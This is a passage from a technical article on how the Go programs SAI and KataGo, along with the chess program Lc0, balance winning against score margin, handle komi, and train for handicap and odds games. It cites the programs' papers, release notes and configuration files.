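Playouts also returned briefly in December 2018, when the runner-up in a computer tournament in Japan combined Leela Zero with another program, Rn, whose playouts compensated for the network's wrong komi. Pascutto pointed this out in a thread about the tournament, *AI Ryusei 2018 result* (Yamashita, 2018). Kensuke Matsuzaki confirmed it and added that playouts did not seem useful when the network's komi was right.

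### SAI: a win rate for every komi

The program SAI, a modified Leela Zero, learns how the win rate depends on komi. For each position its network estimates two numbers, α and β, which give the win rate of the player to move:

win rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

Here x is the number of points the player receives, negative if the player gives them. α is the player's expected lead on the board, and β is how steeply the win rate rises with each point, which is low when the outcome is open and high when the score is nearly settled. Together, α and β give a win rate for every possible komi, whereas Wu and colleagues' network only goes up to 27.5.

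Morandin and colleagues did not think scoring one game under many komi values was a sound way to train such a network. Their reason resembles Pascutto's question on the mailing list. Suppose Black leads by 29 points on the board, gives up 20 of them in slack moves and still wins by 1.5 at a komi of 7.5. The labels then mark the earlier position as lost for Black at every komi from 9.5 up, although Black might have won under most of them by playing for points.

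SAI instead branches its training games. It plays a game from the empty board with a komi near the fair value, and each position in that game has a 2% chance of starting a new one, with the komi set to whatever the network estimates would make the position even. Both sides of the new game have a reason to fight for every point, and the network learns from natural positions at very uneven scores. On a 7-by-7 board, the network could not learn both numbers accurately without the branches.

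SAI can choose a move by averaging the win rate over a range of komi, which is close to what Kaitschick had proposed for playouts. Suppose SAI is 20 points ahead, komi included, with β at 0.3. Its win rate is 99.8%, and a move that loses 2 points lowers it by only 0.2 percentage points. The setting λ determines how far the range extends, and at λ = 0.5 it ends where the win rate is halfway between 99.8% and 50%, which here means giving the opponent about 16 extra points of komi. Averaged from 0 to 16 extra points, a move that keeps the lead at 20 scores 94.2% and the move that loses 2 points scores 90.4%, a gap of 3.8 percentage points.

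SAI sets the range once, at the current position, and uses it throughout the search. If it chose a new range at every later position, a line in which it blundered and fell behind would earn bonus points, which would make the blunder look less serious than it was.

In a second paper, *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) trained the program on the 9-by-9 board and measured how these settings affected its wins. Three strong networks each played 400 games per setting against copies of themselves and a much weaker network, and the opponent always used the real komi. The table shows the strong networks' average wins.

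| Komi in the search | Black, against itself | White, against itself | Black, against the weak network | White, against the weak network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real komi only | 30.0% | 69.2% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Average from the real komi to the even one | 11.5% | 57.3% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| The same, but only when ahead | 29.3% | 60.8% | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| The even komi only | 0.5% | 43.8% | 60.2% | 80.8% |

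The last row shows dynamic komi at full strength, which treats every position as exactly even. With this setting, the program loses almost every game as Black against an equal opponent. A program that is slightly behind needs to take risks, but this one searches as if it had no deficit to make up.

Restricting the average to positions where the program is ahead removes most of the drawback. It also raised White's average winning margin against the weak network from 7.5 points to 24.2. Against an equal opponent, the margin rose from 8.9 points to 18.7, but White's win rate fell by 8 percentage points, so the conflict between points and winning that sceptics had described in 2009 remained.

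SAI benefited less reliably from giving itself points when far behind. Two of the three networks had won less than 5% of their games as White against the weak network when they gave two handicap stones and received some extra komi. At λ = 0.5 they won 12.0% and 22.5%. The third network did not improve, and the effect was inconsistent in less extreme positions.

In the version published in 2020, Morandin and colleagues also compared SAI with Leela Zero on slack moves. Two strong amateurs examined 20 wins by each program over the weak network, without knowing which program had played. They found no slack moves in 18 of SAI's games and in 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI won by an average of 16.0 points and Leela Zero by 6.3. But Leela Zero won 359 of 400 games against SAI.

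In May 2019, SAI played five games on the 9-by-9 board against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur 7 dan about as strong as a low-ranked professional. This match, SAI's best-known result, did not use the averaging. The komi moved two points against SAI after each of its wins. After a loss, the players swapped colours and SAI kept the same disadvantage.

| Game | SAI's colour | Komi | SAI's disadvantage | Winner |
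|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 7.5 | None | SAI by 2.5 points |
| 2 | White | 5.5 | 2 points | SAI by resignation |
| 3 | White | 3.5 | 4 points | SAI by resignation |
| 4 | White | 1.5 | 6 points | Oh by resignation |
| 5 | Black | 13.5 | 6 points | SAI by 1.5 points |

Morandin and colleagues wanted to win the match, so they had SAI maximize its win rate at the real komi. The match therefore tested whether the network could handle unusual komi values, and it evidently could. In the fourth game Oh repeated his moves from the third, and SAI, with two points less, chose a different reply at move 16. SAI also played slack moves again, starting at move 20 of the first game according to its own later analysis.

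## KataGo since 2019: a reward for points and training for unequal players

KataGo is an open-source program from 2019. Like SAI's, its search favors winning by more points, but KataGo does this without changing the komi. Its author, David Wu, is known on Go forums as lightvector and is not the Wu of the 41-output network. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the program and how it learns from games against itself.

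### Komi as an input

KataGo's network takes the komi as an input, so a single network can evaluate positions at different komi values. Pascutto had called getting training games at each komi the hard part. KataGo gets them by drawing a new komi for every game from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, or 10 in 5% of games. Both sides search with their game's komi, so a player who is half a point behind takes the deficit into account when choosing moves.

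In 5% of games, Black also gets free moves at the start, up to three on the full board. In 90% of these games, KataGo uses its network to estimate the expected score and adds that many points to the komi, which makes the game roughly even again.

All of this happens before the game proper begins, and KataGo never shifts the komi during play. In May 2024, the program's sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, let KataGo use either the komi sent by the controlling software or a fixed value chosen by the user. Neither the file nor the paper describes a komi that changes from move to move or within a search.

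Besides the win rate, the network predicts the mean and standard deviation of the final score margin, and who will own each point of the board. Learning to make these predictions makes KataGo stronger even when only winning matters. In two-day training runs, a version trained without them ended up 190 rating points weaker, and the full version reached the same strength with about 1.65 times less computation. Wu's explanation is that a loss alone does not show which part of the board the network misjudged, whereas the final ownership does.

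### A reward for points

KataGo's search maximizes the sum of two rewards. If x is the final score margin, they are:

win reward = 1 for a win, −1 for a loss

score utility = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here b is the width of the board, normally 19, and c is the weight on points, which was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the average margin that its network predicts for the current position. To evaluate a later position, it averages the score utility over a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation that the network predicts for the margin there.

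The arctangent is steep near x₀ and flattens on both sides, so with c = 0.4 the score utility stays between −0.4 and 0.4. A score ten points above x₀ has a utility of 0.12, and a score a hundred points above has a utility of only 0.35. This avoids the problem of the early Monte Carlo programs that averaged margins.

Because the curve flattens away from its centre, x₀, the centre has to follow the score. If x₀ stayed at zero, a program 50 points ahead would gain only 0.008 by raising its margin to 55, compared with 0.066 if x₀ were 50.

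The example of moves A and B shows how this affects a lopsided game. Move B is again worth 5 points more than move A, and the margins have a standard deviation of 20. The table gives the advantage of B over A in each part of the reward, with c = 0.4 and x₀ set to the expected margin after move A.

| Position | Advantage in win reward | Advantage in score utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.197 | 0.043 | 0.240 |
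| 50 points ahead | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.049 |
| 50 points behind | 0.012 | 0.043 | 0.055 |

In the even game, the win reward accounts for about four fifths of the difference between the moves. With a 50-point lead, it accounts for less than a seventh, and the score utility accounts for the rest. The total difference is then a fifth of what it is in the even game, so KataGo recovers only part of the lost signal that dynamic komi recovers in full.

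KataGo still counts a real win as a win, whereas a program that shifts the komi by 50 points treats a 20-point win as a loss. KataGo's reward still jumps at a score of zero, where a loss becomes a win, but it also rises gently around the expected score. The search with a shifted komi chose the adventurous move, but KataGo correctly chooses the solid one, because its total reward is 1.00 for the solid move and 0.86 for the adventurous one.

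KataGo still rewards winning, but it also rewards score. In the example of moves A and B, it would accept a loss of about 2 percentage points of win rate in exchange for 5 points of score. The score bonus can account for 0.8 of the reward's total range of 2.8, a much larger share than in Pachi, which based 4% of each playout's reward on the score.

Wu introduced the score utility to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps. It also seems to have helped the network learn. In short training runs with small networks, reported in an earlier draft of the paper, removing only the score utility slowed learning. KataGo trains its network to predict how the search divides its effort among moves, and without the score utility this effort was spread over more moves. One would expect this if many training positions are already decided and the search has no basis for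 preferring one winning move to another.

### The estimated lead

The average final margin that KataGo predicts differs from its lead. According to KataGo's release notes (*Releases*), older networks might report a 20-point advantage for a player who got one extra stone, although the stone is worth only about 14 points. The networks were right about how such games end, because the side that is behind takes risks to turn the game around and loses another 6 points on average by doing so.

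Since January 2020, KataGo's networks have also estimated the lead, defined as the number of points that would make the game fair. This is the change in komi that a program with full dynamic komi has to find. KataGo shows the lead to the user but does not use it in the search. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, lightvector explained that he was keeping the old average margin for the search because he worried that replacing it would make it mathematically invalid to add the rewards for winning and for points. The worry makes sense, since the win rate and the average margin both describe how the game is likely to end, whereas the lead describes a game with a different komi.

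The May 2024 configuration file keeps the total weight on points at 0.4 but splits it between a score utility that follows the expected margin (0.3) and a static one (0.1). It also moves the centre of the first utility 20% towards zero, up to a limit. When KataGo is ahead, the expected margin therefore lies slightly above the centre, where the curve is already flattening, so losing 10 points lowers the utility more than gaining 10 raises it. This gives KataGo a mild preference for safe moves when ahead and risky ones when behind.

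### Training for unequal players

A reward for points does nothing about the assumption that the opponent is as strong as the program. In January 2020, Wu added a setting called playoutDoublingAdvantage to deal with this. lightvector (2020), in *KataGo new run*, explains the training behind it:

1. In a small share of the training games, one side searches more than the other.
2. The side with more search starts at a disadvantage, either because its opponent has handicap stones or because the komi counts heavily against it.
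3. An extra input tells the network which side it is evaluating.
4. Both sides play to win, and the network learns from the results as usual.

The network soon learns that the side with more search wins more often than the position alone would suggest, especially in complicated positions. It therefore learns to complicate the game when playing the stronger side and to simplify it when playing the weaker one. Because the same network plays both sides, it also learns to avoid, as the weaker side, tricks that work too well for the stronger side.

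When KataGo later plays a handicap game, it searches in the normal way for both players, and only the network's input changes. If KataGo plays White and gives stones, the network receives "stronger side" on White's moves and "weaker side" on Black's. Its win rate then estimates how often White would win from the current position if a stronger player played out the rest of the game against a weaker one. Unlike the program in Dailey's thought experiment, KataGo can tell losing moves apart, and it gives the highest values to those that leave Black with hard problems.

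The correction is partial because it applies only to the network's evaluations of positions where the search stops. Inside the tree, KataGo still picks the best replies it can find for its opponent. It therefore gives no credit to a trap that the search refutes within a few moves, even if a human opponent would probably fall into it.

The weaker player in training is also KataGo, with less search. The setting runs from −3 to 3, and each step away from zero doubles the ratio of search between the two players, so the largest difference is a factor of eight. Wu expected KataGo to play at the level of a very strong amateur even with little search. A player who needs six or seven stones makes different mistakes, which never appeared in the network's training.

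KataGo chooses the setting from the handicap and the komi, on the assumption that the player who gives stones is stronger. The default option in the configuration file appears from its name to cap the advantage at 0.045 doublings per point of the opponent's lead. A four-stone handicap, worth about 50 points, would then allow up to 2.25 doublings, or nearly five times as much search. Users can also set a fixed value.

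The setting was at first meant for games in which KataGo gives stones. A release in March 2020 gave it a negative value by default when KataGo receives them, so that it plays more solidly. By May, KataGo's *Releases* described the default as playing evenly in even games, aggressively when giving stones and safely when receiving them. This approach to a large lead is the opposite of value-based komi in Pachi, which hid the lead from the search. KataGo's search instead assumes that a stronger opponent will try to take the lead away.

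Within days, Wu saw that the new version no longer began handicap games by invading all four corners at the 3-3 point, three lines in from both edges, as earlier versions had. It still played the invasion in even games. He guessed that the invasion settles the corner too quickly and makes the game too easy for a weaker opponent. Players in the thread were impressed by a game in which KataGo gave Black seven stones. A 1 dan who rated Black above their own level thought Black had lost mostly by slowly giving up points, though another player identified two blunders.

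It is unclear how much stronger the setting makes KataGo. According to the configuration file, it "greatly improves handicap strength", and the notes for March 2020 include thanks to users for testing the negative values, but neither source contains any results. The scaling is probably far from optimal, according to the notes, and tuning it to a particular opponent and time limit would likely work better. Wu had no hard data, but his impression was that top amateurs and professionals were still better than KataGo at giving more than six stones, because KataGo doesn't account for what weaker humans find difficult.

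The chess program Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, has gone further in this direction. In chess, the stronger player gives odds by starting without one or more pieces. An Lc0 bot launched in 2023 played without a knight and used a setting called contempt, which makes the program evaluate positions as if it had a rating advantage over its opponent (Lc0, 2023). In one configuration published by Lc0, this advantage was 450 points. The method worked less well the more pieces were missing, and Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that without a bishop the network seemed to play as if it still had one. Volunteers then trained networks specifically for odds games. For knight odds, they used games between the version with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human play (Lc0, 2024). A participant in the project wrote in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that such networks were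 much stronger than contempt alone. Lc0's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that by March 2026 a bot that gives a queen for a knight had scored over 86% in its first 300 or so blitz games against masters, most of them international masters. The main difference from KataGo is that the training games in chess used an opponent that imitated humans.

### Slack moves and endgame errors

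KataGo still sometimes gives up points on purpose. Under Japanese rules, a needless move inside one's own territory loses a point, but according to the January 2020 release notes, KataGo may occasionally play one if it is far enough ahead and the move is safe. In the example with a standard deviation of 20, the reward makes one point worth about 0.4 percentage points of win rate, so it is better to give up a point for a defensive move that raises the win rate by more than that. Wu described KataGo on the forum as "partly but not completely score maximizing".

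Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, compared KataGo with a program that solves certain endgames exactly. They started from 22 problems in a book on the mathematics of Go, all of which White wins by half a point with perfect play. They also used positions reached by playing some of the problems out perfectly, and versions of one problem simplified by removing some areas of the board.

In most of these positions, one kind of move has the best *incentive*, a measure from combinatorial game theory of how much a move improves the position. Other moves may still win, because the rest of the board makes up for the difference. The table shows how often KataGo's strong network found each kind of move, both without search and with a search of 100 positions.

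| Positions | Search | Optimal result | Best incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played-out problems | None | 92.6% | 82.4% |
| Played-out problems | 100 positions | 97.6% | 85.0% |
| Simplified problem | None | 100% | 72.8% |
| Simplified problem | 100 positions | 100% | 73.8% |

Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo concentrates on finding any win and does not learn the small differences between moves. That fits what we know about slack moves, but the test does not measure them directly, because when White is winning by half a point, a move that gives up even one point loses the game. A winning move with a lower incentive therefore has not given up anything yet. A direct test would need decided positions like those that Nakamura and Ishida gave Pachi.

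In games against the exact solver, with 500 positions of search per move, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the played-out problems. More search did not always help. In one of the original problems, only one move wins, but KataGo's estimated win rate stayed below 40% for every move, and after 25,600 positions nearly all of its search went into a losing move. In another, it found a winning move after 1,600 positions and then switched to a losing one. Neither the score utility nor playoutDoublingAdvantage corrects such evaluation errors. These errors are a reason for a program to lead by more than half a point, which the score utility encourages.

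### When a different reward helps

Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis studied the general question in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). They separate the designer's goal from the reward that the program itself maximizes, and ask which reward leads to the best results by the designer's standard:

best reward = the r that maximizes the expected value of the designer's goal when the program maximizes r

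No reward works better than the designer's own goal for a program that can plan perfectly with a correct model of its environment. But a program with limits can achieve that goal better with a different reward. For instance, if it can plan only a few steps ahead, a reward for intermediate progress can guide it towards a goal further away. Sorg and colleagues showed such gains in experiments with several kinds of limits.

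The result holds only if the program is limited in a way that the new reward can compensate for, and if the designer chooses the reward by measuring how well the program does at the real goal. If the original goal is among the candidates, the best candidate cannot be worse than it, but a reward chosen for some other reason could be. The best reward also depends on the program and its environment, so a reward that helps one program may harm another.

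KataGo clearly meets the first condition. The sample configuration limits it to 500 positions per move, and in a lopsided game its win rates for good and slack moves are nearly the same. The candidates also include the original goal, since setting c to zero leaves only the reward for winning.

It is less certain whether the reward for points meets the last condition. Wu chose it partly to help people who analyse their games, and he does not explain in the paper why he lowered its weight from 0.5 to 0.4. In the earlier draft's training runs, networks trained with the reward played better than networks trained without it. This shows that the reward helped KataGo learn, but not that a finished network wins more games by using it.

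The result does not directly cover playoutDoublingAdvantage, which changes KataGo's prediction of how the opponent will play but not the reward. If the opponent really is weaker, the changed prediction is more accurate, which would help even a program with unlimited search.
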